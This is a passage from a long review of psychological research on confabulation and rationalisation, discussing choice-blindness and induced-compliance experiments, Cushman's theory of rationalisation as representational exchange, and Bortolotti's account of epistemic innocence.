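In induced-compliance experiments, people give reasons for a view they know is not their own. These experiments became the leading test of dissonance theory, including its claim that discomfort drives the change in attitude, although many of the best known had only about 20 people per group. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated one of them with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Croyle and Cooper ran the original in 1983 with 30 participants and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

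In the replication, 1,891 students wrote essays in favour of an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees, after being reminded that taking part was voluntary. Another 1,725 were told to write the same kind of essay, and 1,282 wrote about something neutral. The first two groups' attitudes to the policy did not differ significantly, although students who felt free to refuse were expected to move furthest towards it. Together, those two groups did differ from the students who wrote a neutral essay.

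Both theories predict an effect of choice, so its absence is awkward for both. The remaining difference suggests that producing arguments for a view can make people more favourable to it, whether or not they chose to argue. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes an older experiment by Janis and King with a similar result. People who argued aloud for an estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, were more likely to adopt it than people who did not argue.

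Defenders of dissonance theory could reply that the students who were instructed to write also felt some discomfort, as Vaidis and colleagues allow. But if so, the comparison that supported the theory for decades was never a good test of it. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) add that underpowered studies are common throughout dissonance research.

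### Coming to like the rejected face

In choice-blindness experiments, people both believe they made a choice and give reasons for it. Johansson and colleagues used the card trick to see whether this affects later choices. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs. For six pairs, they also explained their choice and rated both faces. The experimenter had switched the cards for three of those six. Participants then chose from all the pairs again, without any switches, and rated each face on its own.

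People who had received the face they wanted chose it again 93% of the time. After a switch, people chose their original favourite again only 57% of the time. When they had not reported the switch, this fell to 44%, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not. In the final ratings, the original favourite scored 1.2 points out of ten higher than the other face after ordinary trials, but only 0.2 points higher after switches. The gap shrank mostly because people gave the rejected face higher ratings. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot explain the result, because chance determined which face a participant received.

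People may also come to like whatever they look at for longer. To test this, Johansson and colleagues had another 20 people look for ten seconds at some of the faces they had chosen and some they had rejected, without misleading them about which was which. These people later stuck to their original choice 88% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78% after looking at the rejected one. Among 20 people who went through the usual card trick, the figures were 83% after ordinary trials and 62% after switches. Johansson and colleagues conclude that extra exposure cannot be the mechanism. It probably isn't the whole mechanism, but each percentage comes from only 60 choices, so the difference between the 10-point and 22-point drops could easily be due to chance.

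Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception over dissonance, mainly because their early eye-tracking data showed no pupil widening, and so no sign of discomfort, after unreported switches. This argument is now much weaker, because both Grassi's team and the Lund group later found wider pupils after such switches.

The order of the ratings is also a problem. Participants always rated their supposed choice before the other face, so they may have given the first face a higher score out of habit and then stuck to it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) raise this objection in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. They had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer and rate them in random order about six minutes later. For half of the 20 pairs, participants only chose. For the rest, they also typed an explanation of either their real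 choice or a switched one. The table shows how strongly they preferred their original choice, in standard deviations of their own ratings. It covers the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later.

| | Minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a switched choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

People's preference for the face they had originally chosen grew stronger after they explained a real choice and weaker after they explained a switched one, although on average they still liked their original favourite better. Two weeks later, the differences had gone. The study does not show that the explanations caused the temporary change, because people who typed an explanation also saw the face again and were reminded that they had supposedly chosen it.

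### Political opinions a week later

Strandberg and colleagues applied the method to opinions that people have more reason to care about. At Lund University, 140 people used a tablet to mark on a scale how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of schools from local authorities to the state. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and each participant went over four answers, including those two, with an experimenter. Half of the participants only read out their position on the scale, while the others also explained it. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

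People's opinions hardly changed when they had corrected an altered answer. When they had accepted it, their opinion moved towards it by about 24 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and a week later was still about 13 points from where it had started. In 73% of these cases, they switched from agreeing to disagreeing or vice versa within minutes, and in 41% they were still on the other side after a week. Opinions switched sides for only 10% to 12% of corrected and unaltered answers.

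People had been less confident of the accepted answers from the start, so those answers are not a random sample. The tablet altered answers at random, so comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem. By that comparison, the alteration moved opinions by about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points after a week. A false report of what a person thinks can therefore shift a political opinion for at least a week, though the average shift is small by then. Strandberg and colleagues replicated their findings with another 232 people. Among them, those who did better on a short reasoning test corrected more of the altered answers, while political involvement made no difference.

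It is unclear why these changes outlasted the ones in Singapore. The follow-up came sooner, and there were many more participants. Another possible reason is that a person who has thought of a good argument for state-run schools can use it again when the subject comes up, while praise for a stranger's smile has little later use.

### Witnesses who accepted altered answers

A false answer can also change what people say they remember. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. An experimenter used removable stickers to alter three answers on each form, and participants then discussed and justified their answers. They corrected 61% of the altered answers, often apologising for having misread the statement or marked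 the wrong end of the scale.

Participants filled in a second questionnaire straight afterwards. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 68% had moved towards the alteration, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers had changed at all. Fewer than 68% of the false answers may have become memories, because the researchers counted a move from "no" to "don't know" as a move towards a false "yes", and people may have wanted to stand by what they had just said. Stille and colleagues accept that the results do not establish a lasting change in memory.

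Even people who rejected an altered answer may have been influenced by it. When they marked the scale again, 64% of their new marks were shifted from their original mark in the direction of the alteration. However, if someone had first marked the very end of the scale, any shift had to be in that direction.

### How much the reasons add

Everyone in the witness study justified their answers, so its results cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of believing the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning people either to argue for their supposed opinions or only to read them out. Among people who accepted a false answer, opinions moved by about 20 points within minutes if they only read it out, and by about 29 points if they also argued for it. Taken at face value, about two-thirds of the change in those who argued came from believing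 the false answer and one-third from defending it. Strandberg and colleagues found no sign that the extra change faded faster than the rest.

Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, accordingly treats confabulated reasoning as an important cause of the change. But the figure of one-third may be too high. People who had to argue corrected 53% of the altered answers, while those who only read them out corrected 44%. This difference could be due to chance, but having to defend a false answer may also have made people notice it when they held a firm opinion. The altered answers they accepted would then have more often concerned weaker opinions, which are easier to change. When Strandberg and colleagues included all the altered answers, corrected or not, arguing added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. According to a secondary summary, 1Cademy's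 *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), people who talked for longer did not change their attitudes more, as might be expected if their arguments caused the change.

One-third could also be too low, since people who only read out an answer may have justified it silently. Still, the blind-choice experiments also suggest that belief matters more, because people's preferences changed even though nobody asked them for a reason. Giving reasons probably adds a smaller effect. The tuition-fee essays suggest that giving reasons can have an effect even when people know the view is not their own.

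These experiments measured people's attitudes only to the faces, proposals and details they had already discussed. They show that the director might come to think better of Tim, but they didn't test whether she would give experience more weight when judging new candidates, which would matter most for her next decision. Researchers could test this with the card trick. If a participant explains a switched choice by praising the woman's dark hair, they could show the participant new pairs of faces and see whether she chooses dark-haired women more often than before.

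## Whether rationalisation helps people learn from their own behaviour

In the experiments with altered answers and switched faces, people's opinions moved towards the answers and choices that researchers had falsely attributed to them, so they learned nothing true from the change. Outside the laboratory, people mostly explain things they really did, and the causes of those actions may carry useful information that they have never put into words. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people extract this information by inventing reasons for what they did and then believing them. He also argues that evolution favoured rationalisation because it improves later reasoning.

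### The infant at the ledge

Cushman gives the example of an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct alone, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid a fall. In this account, the infant afterwards adopts a belief or desire that would have made pulling back sensible, such as the belief that heights are dangerous. That belief did not cause the action, but it is true, and not by accident, since infants have the instinct only because falls killed some of their ancestors' rivals. The example is only an illustration, as Cushman cites no measurements of what infants believe before and after they pull back.

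Cushman contrasts instinct with planning, in which a person predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one that best satisfies her desires. Habits and social norms, like instincts, guide people without this calculation. Natural selection shapes instincts, reward shapes habits, and cultures tend to keep norms that serve their members. He infers that the actions people take from instinct, habit or norms are usually worth doing, even if nobody can say why.

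Cushman's example of a norm comes from Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafoods, most of which are toxic. A woman who avoids them only because others do could conclude that the foods are dangerous, and then decide not to give them to her baby or to sick relatives. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, in a commentary on Cushman, point out that most of these women told interviewers they already believed the foods were risky. The women may have reached this belief by rationalising, but they may also have heard it from their mothers, so the case does not show that rationalisation produced it.

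Habits are harder to fit into the theory, because people form habits and beliefs from the same experiences. Cushman replies that a person may forget what she ate at a restaurant but remember that she liked the place. Habits can also suggest new goals. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving may explain that she wanted to catch her opponent off balance, and can then plan with that goal in mind. Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object that people rarely need to rationalise habits. If a habit works, they argue, the person already had the belief and desire behind it. If it misfires, as when someone turns on the light in a sleeping baby's room, she just says she forgot about the baby. This seems right about light switches, but it does not cover the restaurant example, where the person remembers liking the place but has forgotten why.

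### A useful fiction

Cushman calls the infant's new belief part of a useful fiction, because the infant did not act on any belief but the new one can guide later choices. His view differs from self-perception theory in that people create thoughts they did not have, rather than discover ones they did. He suggests that when people ask why they did something, they are often answering a different question: "What facts would have made that worth doing?"

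Cushman argues that a belief is useful even when instinct already keeps the infant away from the edge, because different ways of storing information suit different tasks. An instinct to pull back is fast but inflexible, and it would not make a child keep her younger brother away from the stairs. A belief that heights are dangerous could. Cushman calls any process that translates information from one such form into another "representational exchange".

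Rationalisation is only one example. Most people can recall that 25 + 25 is 50 but have to work out 26 + 52, and a cashier who keeps working out the same sum will eventually memorise it. An Olympic skier who goes over a course in her hotel room turns a plan into something closer to a habit, so she does not have to think at 80 miles an hour. Someone who notices that nobody is eating the roast beef may infer that something is wrong with it. Philosophers do something similar when they adjust their principles and their intuitions about particular cases to fit each other.

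These examples make it plausible that people often convert information from one form to another. However, most of them do not involve a false explanation. The skier, for example, has no mistaken belief about why she turned left. The examples therefore give little support to the more specific claim that people benefit from inventing reasons.

### Inverse planning

To infer the beliefs and desires that would best explain an action is to plan in reverse, and psychologists call it inverse planning. Cushman gives the usual formula:

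P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The left side is the probability that someone has certain beliefs and desires, given what she did. It is proportional to the probability that a person with them would act that way, multiplied by how probable those beliefs and desires were before she acted (the prior).

The prior rules out absurd explanations. If snakes shot crossbows, it would make sense to recoil from them, but anyone who knows a little about animals will give this idea a prior close to zero. Cushman claims only that simpler processes, such as a dislike of inconsistency, may lead to roughly the same answers as the formula, not that people work through it in their heads.

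One action can fit several explanations. A woman may pull back from a ledge because she thinks it is unsafe, or because she thinks it is safe but hates heights. Cushman would count either her belief that the ledge is unsafe or her dislike of heights as useful. But they have different consequences, since only the belief gives her a reason to warn other people.

Some invented numbers, which are not Cushman's, show what the inference requires. Suppose the woman starts out thinking that there is a 0.3 probability that the ledge is dangerous. She assumes that she would pull back with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.2 if it were safe. To keep the calculation short, it takes for granted that she does not want to fall and asks only about the ledge. After she pulls back, the probability that it is dangerous is

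(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

### When the inference misleads

Whether she should believe this figure depends on what actually made her pull back. In the table, her assumptions stay the same but the real cause varies.

| What made her pull back | Real probability of pulling back (dangerous ledge, safe ledge) | Probability of danger that the evidence supports | Probability she arrives at |
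|---|---|---|---|
| An instinct that distinguishes dangerous ledges from safe ones | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A very cautious instinct | 0.99, 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Chance | the same for both | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| The belief she formed last time | no new information | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The fiction does no harm with the first instinct. She wrongly thinks she acted on a judgement about the ledge, but her instinct detects danger as well as she believes her judgement does.

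The cautious instinct may be even better for survival, because stepping back needlessly does little harm and a fall can kill. But she would step back from most safe ledges too, so her stepping back is only weak evidence that this one is dangerous. A useful instinct can therefore be a poor source of beliefs, which is a weak point in Cushman's argument. His example from Fiji illustrates this, since he notes that the taboo also covers several harmless seafoods related to the toxic ones. He could reply that the woman should acquire a strong desire to stay away from ledges rather than a belief that they are dangerous. That desire might keep her alive, but it would not make her beliefs about the world more accurate.

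If she pulled back by chance, she has learned nothing about the ledge and should stay at 0.30. Cushman expects people to ignore actions they can easily recognise as mistakes. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake, for example, will probably not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. But this doesn't protect people from mistakes they can't recognise, such as the one made by the director who hired Tim. Her bias would have led her to choose him regardless of his experience, so her choice is no evidence that he had more experience.

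In the last row, the woman returns to the ledge and pulls back because she now believes it is dangerous. If she treats this as new evidence and applies the formula again, starting from 0.66, she counts the same evidence twice and gets 0.90. Counting it a third time, on another visit, would take her to 0.98.

Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka raise a related problem in their commentary. Suppose someone walks his dog along the road instead of the river without knowing why, and decides he must be afraid of the river. The next day he still has the original impulse, so he avoids the river more strongly than his new fear alone would explain. This makes him more afraid, and he could end up "absolutely terrified". His fear would keep growing only if he kept forgetting that he had already drawn a conclusion from the same impulse.

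Adina Roskies points out in another commentary that an invented belief, once adopted, causes later actions, so explanations that mention it become true. This makes the double counting harder to notice. When the woman pulls back on her second visit and says she did so because she thinks the ledge is dangerous, she is right about her reason, but she has no grounds for being more certain of the danger than before. To keep her estimate at 0.66, she would have to remember where the belief came from. Cushman leaves open how people decide when to extract information from an action, but his theory works only if they do this selectively.

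### How much there is to explain

In some of the 26 commentaries on Cushman's article, researchers question whether rationalisation is common or powerful enough to need such a theory. Dahl and Waltzer think that it is rare and mostly affects choices between options people like about equally. Cushman describes people as making gross errors and cites Sharot and colleagues' experiment with holiday destinations, but Dahl and Waltzer note that the average rating of a supposedly chosen destination in that experiment rose by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Tom Stafford calculates that this is about 1% of the scale, compared with about 13% in the founding experiment on cognitive dissonance, which had 20 people in each group.

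Changes this small undermine the claim that people make gross errors, but inverse planning predicts them in this case. If a person rates Greece and Thailand equally and then picks Greece, her choice gives her very little information about either country, so she should hardly change her ratings. A jump of three points would be much harder to defend as a rational inference. But people cannot learn much from such small changes, so it is harder to believe that evolution favoured rationalisation because of them.

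Dahl and Waltzer also offer evidence that people's stated reasons often guide their judgements. They and their colleagues asked adolescents and adults about pushing one person to his death to save five others. In the first study, 81% said this would be wrong, and nearly half of those said that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In a second study, the researchers described the victim as someone who had tried to kill the other five, and only 27% said that pushing him would be wrong. This is good evidence that the victim's innocence mattered, but it does not rule out other influences. Cushman's argument requires only that instinct, habit or norms have a partial influence, because he accepts that most choices combine these with reasoning.

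Warren Tierney and Eric Luis Uhlmann cite studies that followed people over time, in which attitudes predicted later behaviour far better than behaviour predicted later attitudes. This suggests people do not often revise their attitudes to fit what they have done. But someone who has eaten the same breakfast for years has little left to infer from eating it again, so studies of familiar behaviour may miss what people learn from doing something new.

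### Reasons that favour the person who gives them

The inverse-planning formula is the same whether people are explaining their own actions or someone else's, but Tomer Ullman points out in his commentary that in practice they tend to be kinder to themselves. If he does not study for a test, he blames the dull material, but if someone else does not study, he thinks that person is lazy. In his example, both were actually just tired and hungry. Ullman thinks it begs the question to reply that he knows he is not lazy, because on Cushman's theory people construct such facts about themselves rather than observe them.

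Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that people rationalise to protect their self-image, and so stay motivated. He cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. People who eat meat regularly learn nothing about cows from eating it once more, so if rationalisation worked by extracting information from behaviour, their opinion should not have changed. A wish to think well of themselves explains the change better.

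In an example from Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel, a newspaper seller accidentally gives a customer, Dana, $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that a man who cannot count change should not be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. She would have condemned anyone else for doing the same. Ellis and Schwitzgebel consider this the typical kind of rationalisation. Dana finds her reasons before she acts, and might not have kept the money without them, so she has no completed action to learn from.

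In *Rationalization as representational exchange*, his reply to the commentaries, Cushman (2020) accepts that there are two varieties of rationalisation, motivated reasoning and representational exchange, with different functions and consequences. He also accepts that exchange can take place before an action as well as after it. Distinguishing the two varieties lets him explain Dana's excuses as motivated reasoning, but it also narrows the theory. Its supporters could then classify every useful rationalisation as exchange and every flattering one as motivated reasoning.

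To avoid this, they would need a way to tell the two varieties apart that does not depend on how things turned out. Jason D'Cruz asks in his commentary whether the two varieties rely on the same mental processes, and whether people prone to one are also prone to the other. If the same process produces both the infant's useful belief and Dana's excuses, any estimate of its average benefit has to include the excuses.

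### Errors that spread

An invented belief can do damage if it is false, even if it flatters nobody, because people rely on their beliefs when they make other plans. D'Cruz describes a scientist whose colleagues warn her that her research programme is unsound. She carries on, and decides that they cannot understand such original work. Because she believes this, she may ignore the same advice later, when her career depends on taking it.

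Cushman acknowledges that if people's actions came only from sound reasoning or from mistakes, rationalisation would only spread the mistakes. He thinks it is worth having because many actions come from instincts, habits and norms that are useful without being rational. It will sometimes go wrong, he argues, but "on average, over time, it pays". This depends on how often each kind of action occurs and how much is at stake, and D'Cruz is right that only evidence can settle it.

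Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg doubt that rationalisation is beneficial on average in modern life. They imagine a worker who saves little for retirement because she is unknowingly copying her older colleagues, and who then finds reasons for it. Her colleagues can rely on generous pensions that she won't have, and she could more easily have noticed this difference if she had known where her behaviour came from. She also can't learn from repeated attempts, because people usually retire only once. The same is true of choosing an education or a spouse. The Weinbergs accept that errors sometimes cancel out. For example, an investor who is too afraid of losses may do better if she also overestimates her ability to pick shares. They regard it as an open question whether rationalisation does more good than harm overall.

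Tierney and Uhlmann cite some evidence that supports one part of Cushman's theory but casts doubt on another. Uhlmann and colleagues gave people a moral dilemma and varied whether the people to be sacrificed were Black or white Americans. The victims' race affected whether participants endorsed the principle of judging an action by its consequences. Participants then applied the principle they had endorsed to a second dilemma, even when the victims' race was different. So people can apply an invented reason to a new case, which they must do to learn from it. But in this experiment they carried over the effects of a racial bias, which most of them would presumably have wanted to correct.

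Uhlmann and Cohen found in another study that people who rationalised their hiring decisions discriminated more by gender and considered themselves more objective. This closely matches the director's case, but it does not show that rationalising made anyone discriminate. The researchers also chose situations where they expected bias, so these studies cannot show how often rationalisation does harm.

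### What would confirm the theory

Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle argue in their commentary that Cushman offers little evidence of when rationalisation's benefits occur. They derive from his theory the predictions that training people to rationalise should improve their plans, that preventing rationalisation should make plans worse, and that people who rationalise often should plan better than those who do not. As possible support, they mention that cognitive behavioural therapy, which may encourage rationalisation, improves problem solving. But this therapy also teaches people to question their explanations, so the improvement may come from that instead. Saxe and Nettle add that dwelling too much on past actions is associated with depression and anxiety.

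A convincing experiment would need to control what people's actions could teach them. In a foraging game, researchers could reward players for picking mushrooms that fit a hidden rule, until the players chose well but still could not state the rule. Half of the players would explain their choices, and the rest would only describe them. All of them would then face a new problem that they could solve only by knowing the rule, such as advising another player who has different mushrooms to choose from.

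If Cushman is right, the players who explained their choices should give better advice. The researchers could give other players rewards at random, so that their habits contained no information. Explaining should then either make these players' advice worse or, if they can tell that the habit is worthless, have no effect. Some players could explain the same choice several times, to test whether they become more confident without learning anything new. Others could explain a stranger's choices, to test whether people draw worse conclusions when their own reputation for good sense is at stake.

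Computer simulations could help to work out when the theory holds. A programmer could give two artificial foragers the same habits, let only one infer beliefs from its own behaviour, and compare how well they cope as the habits become less reliable. This would show when making such inferences is an advantage, but not whether people learn this way. Cushman draws on existing models of this kind but says he is not offering a new one.

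### Learning without the fiction

The infant benefits from believing that heights are dangerous. It gains nothing more from thinking that this belief made it pull back, and an adult could do without that idea. She could think, "I stepped back before I had time to think. I usually do that for a good reason, so the ledge is probably dangerous." If she judges her reflexes correctly, she will arrive at the same 0.66. If she knows that they are overcautious, she can choose a figure closer to 0.35, which she would have no reason to do if she thought she had acted on a considered judgement.

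Saxe and Nettle point out that people already explain some of their actions this way, by saying "I always do that" or "it just feels bad". The foraging game could test how much such explanations help. Some players would learn that their choices came from a trained habit, and then guess what the habit might be responding to. If their advice was as good as that of players who explained their choices in the ordinary way, it would be hard to argue that learning depends on a false explanation.

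Cushman's possible answer is that people are practised at explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, and overuse these explanations even for other people's behaviour. They may understand instinct and habit much less well, though researchers have hardly studied that understanding. Inventing reasons lets them learn from an instinct without knowing what an instinct is. That may explain why people rationalise, but it gives them less reason to continue once they know better. An infant cannot reason about its own reflexes, but the director could admit that something had drawn her to Tim and read both CVs again.

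## Whether confabulation supports a person's sense of being an agent

If the director admitted that something unknown had drawn her to Tim, she would have to give up her belief that she hired him for good reasons, which Bortolotti thinks would be a real loss. Cushman values invented reasons for what people can learn from them. Bortolotti argues that invented reasons can help even when people learn nothing from them, because a person who can give a reason feels in charge of what she does, and people who feel in charge pursue their goals better, including the goal of finding things out.

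### From an invented reason to a sense of agency

Bortolotti's argument starts from the fact that people who confabulate don't know what caused their choice. The true explanation may be unknown to them, too far-fetched to take seriously, or "motivationally unavailable", a term she takes from the philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett for explanations that people resist because they conflict with their view of themselves. They usually think they know why they chose as they did, so it doesn't occur to them to say that they don't.

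The reason they invent makes the choice look reasoned. The director's answer about experience is what a competent employer would say. It also lets her see herself as someone who values experience in her staff, and she can use that idea to make sense of past decisions and guide later ones. According to Bortolotti, this supports the director's perceived agency, her sense of herself as competent and largely coherent.

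Finally, Bortolotti claims that perceived agency brings epistemic benefits, meaning that it helps people acquire, keep and use information. People who feel capable persist after setbacks, and people who believe they act for good reasons may try harder to do so next time. Giving an explanation can also bring such benefits regardless of how anyone feels. Once the director has said that Tim had more experience, her colleagues can dispute it, and she can ask herself whether experience should count for so much.

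Coherence is only as good as the principles behind it, however, as Jefferson's example of the woman who walks past beggars illustrates.

### Why the true explanation might not help

Bortolotti accepts that a true explanation represents the world better than an invented one, but she doubts that it would support a person's sense of agency as well. If an experimenter tells a shopper about position effects, and she concludes that she chose her stockings because they were on the right, this won't make her feel like a discerning customer. Unlike that explanation, "I like soft stockings" gives her something to look for next time.

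Bortolotti is probably right about how this feels in the shop. But a shopper who knows about position effects can look at the goods in a different order, and a director who knows about her bias can ask for CVs without names. Both would then have more control over their choices, which is a better basis for feeling like an agent than a false explanation. Bortolotti herself would favour teaching schoolchildren about hidden influences if it reduced confabulation, and she suggests that strategies for counteracting such influences could strengthen people's sense of agency. If so, a true explanation can support that sense just as an invented one can, provided people also learn how to counteract the influence.

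Murray and Finocchiaro think Bortolotti should not rely on evidence that priming, passing emotions and implicit biases have a large influence on behaviour. For example, she cites an experiment by Simone Schnall and colleagues in which people made harsher moral judgements when there was a bad smell or a dirty desk in the room. Meta-analyses show small effects, and Murray and Finocchiaro also object that many such findings hold only under narrow conditions. They do not think this refutes her, because invented reasons could be useful even if hidden influences were uncommon.

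But it does weaken her contrast between invented and true explanations. If bias tipped a close decision, the true explanation would be that the director weighed experience and confidence, found the candidates nearly equal, and chose Tim because of her bias. That is uncomfortable to hear, but it still describes someone who mostly chose for reasons.

### The two conditions of epistemic innocence

In a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015) that summarizes her work, Sullivan-Bissett calls a faulty belief epistemically innocent if it brings the person a significant epistemic benefit that they could not get from a less faulty alternative available to them at the time.

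Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, compare these conditions to defences in criminal law. Self-defence justifies injuring an attacker because it prevents serious harm, while duress excuses an act because the person could not have done otherwise. An epistemically innocent belief may still do more harm than good. In *Delusions revisited*, on The Brains Blog, Bortolotti adds that such beliefs remain irrational despite their benefits.

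The shopper meets the second condition more easily than the first. She can't cite a position effect she has never heard of, but she gains very little by praising her stockings. Bortolotti concedes that appearing competent may not matter so much when people are choosing nightgowns and stockings. If the pairs are identical, the shopper has also acquired a false belief about them, so it is hard to find a significant epistemic benefit.

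### Roger rejects Katie

Sullivan-Bissett applies the two conditions to an invented recruiter called Roger, who considers himself an egalitarian. Roger reads CVs with names on them and invites no women to interview. One of the women, Katie, has a CV at least as good as those of some men he invites, and he would have invited her if her CV had had a man's name on it. Roger explains his decision by saying that her CV was weaker.

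Sullivan-Bissett sees two benefits in this explanation. It puts Roger's belief about the CV into words, so he can reflect on it and others can correct it. It also keeps his beliefs about himself consistent, because he can still think of himself as an egalitarian even though he rejected Katie. She argues that the true explanation is motivationally unavailable to him, because he does not want to recognise such a bias in himself or have others recognise it.

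The second benefit is doubtful. Roger's beliefs fit together only because he has added a false one about Katie's CV, and the inconsistency he avoids might have led him to discover his bias. The first benefit is more plausible, but it depends on somebody rereading the CV. If his colleagues trust him, they may come to believe that Katie was a weak candidate. Bortolotti accepts in *Confabulation*, on The Brains Blog, that an explanation like this makes the bias harder to detect, although it gives the rest of the panel a claim to challenge.

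Sullivan-Bissett's other example leaves even less room for correction. Sylvia, who thinks of herself as an egalitarian, crosses the road to avoid a black man and explains that he was behaving threateningly. Unlike Katie's CV, the man will be gone by the time anyone asks, so a friend who doubts her explanation has nothing to check.

Motivational unavailability is also a lenient standard. Only his unwillingness stops Roger from considering the possibility of bias. If unwillingness is enough to make an alternative unavailable, the people most determined to avoid an unwelcome truth will meet the second condition most easily.

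### A walk on the beach

The argument is stronger for some patients with memory loss. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a woman with dementia who vividly remembers walking on the beach with her parents that morning, though the walk took place 60 years ago. Her memory falsely implies that her parents are alive and that she is still young, but it preserves the fact that she lived near the sea and loved those walks. She cannot retrieve the correct date, so she must either remember the walk wrongly or not remember it at all.

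She benefits from what is left of the memory, although the wrong date that comes with it does not help her know who she is. The neuropsychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou described a different case, that of RM, a man with brain damage after a car accident. RM had once been named football player of the year at school, but often said he had won the award four or five years in a row. He still remembered the true part, and the extra awards could only make him feel better about himself. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that such embellishments can still have an epistemic benefit, because people under less stress concentrate better and are more willing to talk to others.

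Listeners who notice the errors may also lose trust in the patient and talk to her less. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett accept that this happens, but reply that an inaccurate story may still keep a conversation going better than silence would. They cite research in which even a little social contact improved memory and thinking. They also cite a study by Addis and Tippett in which people with Alzheimer's disease who had lost more of their personal memories gave fewer and vaguer answers about who they were. None of this research compares patients who misremember with patients who simply forget, and Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett say that their proposal needs more evidence.

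Whether a patient has an alternative may depend on who she is talking to. Fotopoulou encouraged RM's carers to respond to his stories with interest and discreetly add correct background information where they could. If someone did this for the woman who remembers the beach, she might keep her memory and still have the conversation, but with fewer false beliefs. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett know of no treatment for dementia that would bring the same benefits with fewer drawbacks, but a well-informed listener might provide some of those benefits.

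### Saying "I don't know"

Healthy people could say that they don't know instead of confabulating. Bortolotti first replies that they typically can't, because they don't realize that they don't know, although a director who had learned how unreliable such explanations are could at least doubt her own.

People can also fail to find a reason for their judgment. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about a brother and sister who secretly slept together once, used two forms of contraception and felt closer afterwards. Most said this was wrong but struggled to explain why. Some mentioned inbreeding or harm to the relationship, although the story had ruled these out. Haidt called this difficulty moral dumbfounding. Bortolotti treats being dumbfounded as the only alternative to confabulating when the true explanation is unavailable.

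Her second reply depends on how listeners understand "I don't know". The conversation may end there if they take it to mean that the choice had no reason. But Bortolotti grants that if they think there is an answer the speaker has not found, "I don't know" would encourage discussion at least as well as an invented reason, and invite more exchange of views. People can therefore get the benefit of conversation without confabulating, and only the benefit of feeling competent still seems to require an invented reason.

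Even that may not require a confabulation, because people can offer a guess instead. The director could say, "I think it was his experience, but I'm not certain. Could someone else compare the CVs?" Her colleagues would have the same claim to check and more encouragement to do so. She might feel a little less sure of herself, but many people would consider this a competent way to run a hiring panel.

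### A victim who excuses her partner

In a commentary on Bortolotti's book about epistemic innocence, Elly Vintiadis asks whether the account excuses too much. As Bortolotti retells it on The Brains Blog, Vintiadis describes a victim of domestic violence who says that her partner didn't mean to push her, that he had drunk too much, or that all couples fight. These explanations help her feel less helpless. Because she thinks nothing unusual is happening, she also talks about her partner's behavior, which gives others a chance to persuade her that it is abuse. Her excuses therefore seem to qualify as epistemically innocent.

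Vintiadis objects that where violence against women is common, nobody is likely to challenge the excuses. The woman will be no closer to understanding her situation, so her explanation will bring her no real epistemic benefit.

Bortolotti answers that a belief can have the potential for epistemic innocence, and that whether it fulfils this potential depends on the person's state of mind, their evidence and the people around them. She says she wants to allow that some irrational beliefs have epistemic benefits, without declaring any particular belief innocent. Raising the possibility should lead people to look for evidence in each case, and to consider whether someone lacks the resources to face a bleak reality before dismissing them as irrational.

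This avoids the objection, but it leaves Bortolotti with a more modest theory. A friend who hears the woman's excuses cannot infer that they do her any epistemic good, and has good reason to challenge them. The case also shows that a person's sense of agency can far exceed their actual control. The woman may feel less helpless because she has explained the violence away, while she remains in as much danger as before.

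### Feeling competent and learning more

In a later post on Imperfect Cognitions, Bortolotti describes the benefits of confabulation as primarily psychological and says she does not think it is good for people overall. She argues that the psychological benefit can lead to an epistemic one, relying on research that links confidence to persistence, planning and problem solving. But most things that make people feel better could help them learn in this way. Confidence can also discourage inquiry, since a director who is satisfied with her explanation has less reason to read the CVs again.

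It is hard to test whether invented reasons support a person's sense of being an agent, because researchers can seldom tell what caused someone's behaviour in everyday life (Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues, 2017). One solution is for researchers to cause the behaviour themselves. *Explaining unexplainable food choices* (Adriaanse, Kroese and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier experiments in which people felt worse after hidden prompts led them to break their own standards. People did not feel worse if they had an unrelated goal that seemed to explain what they had done.

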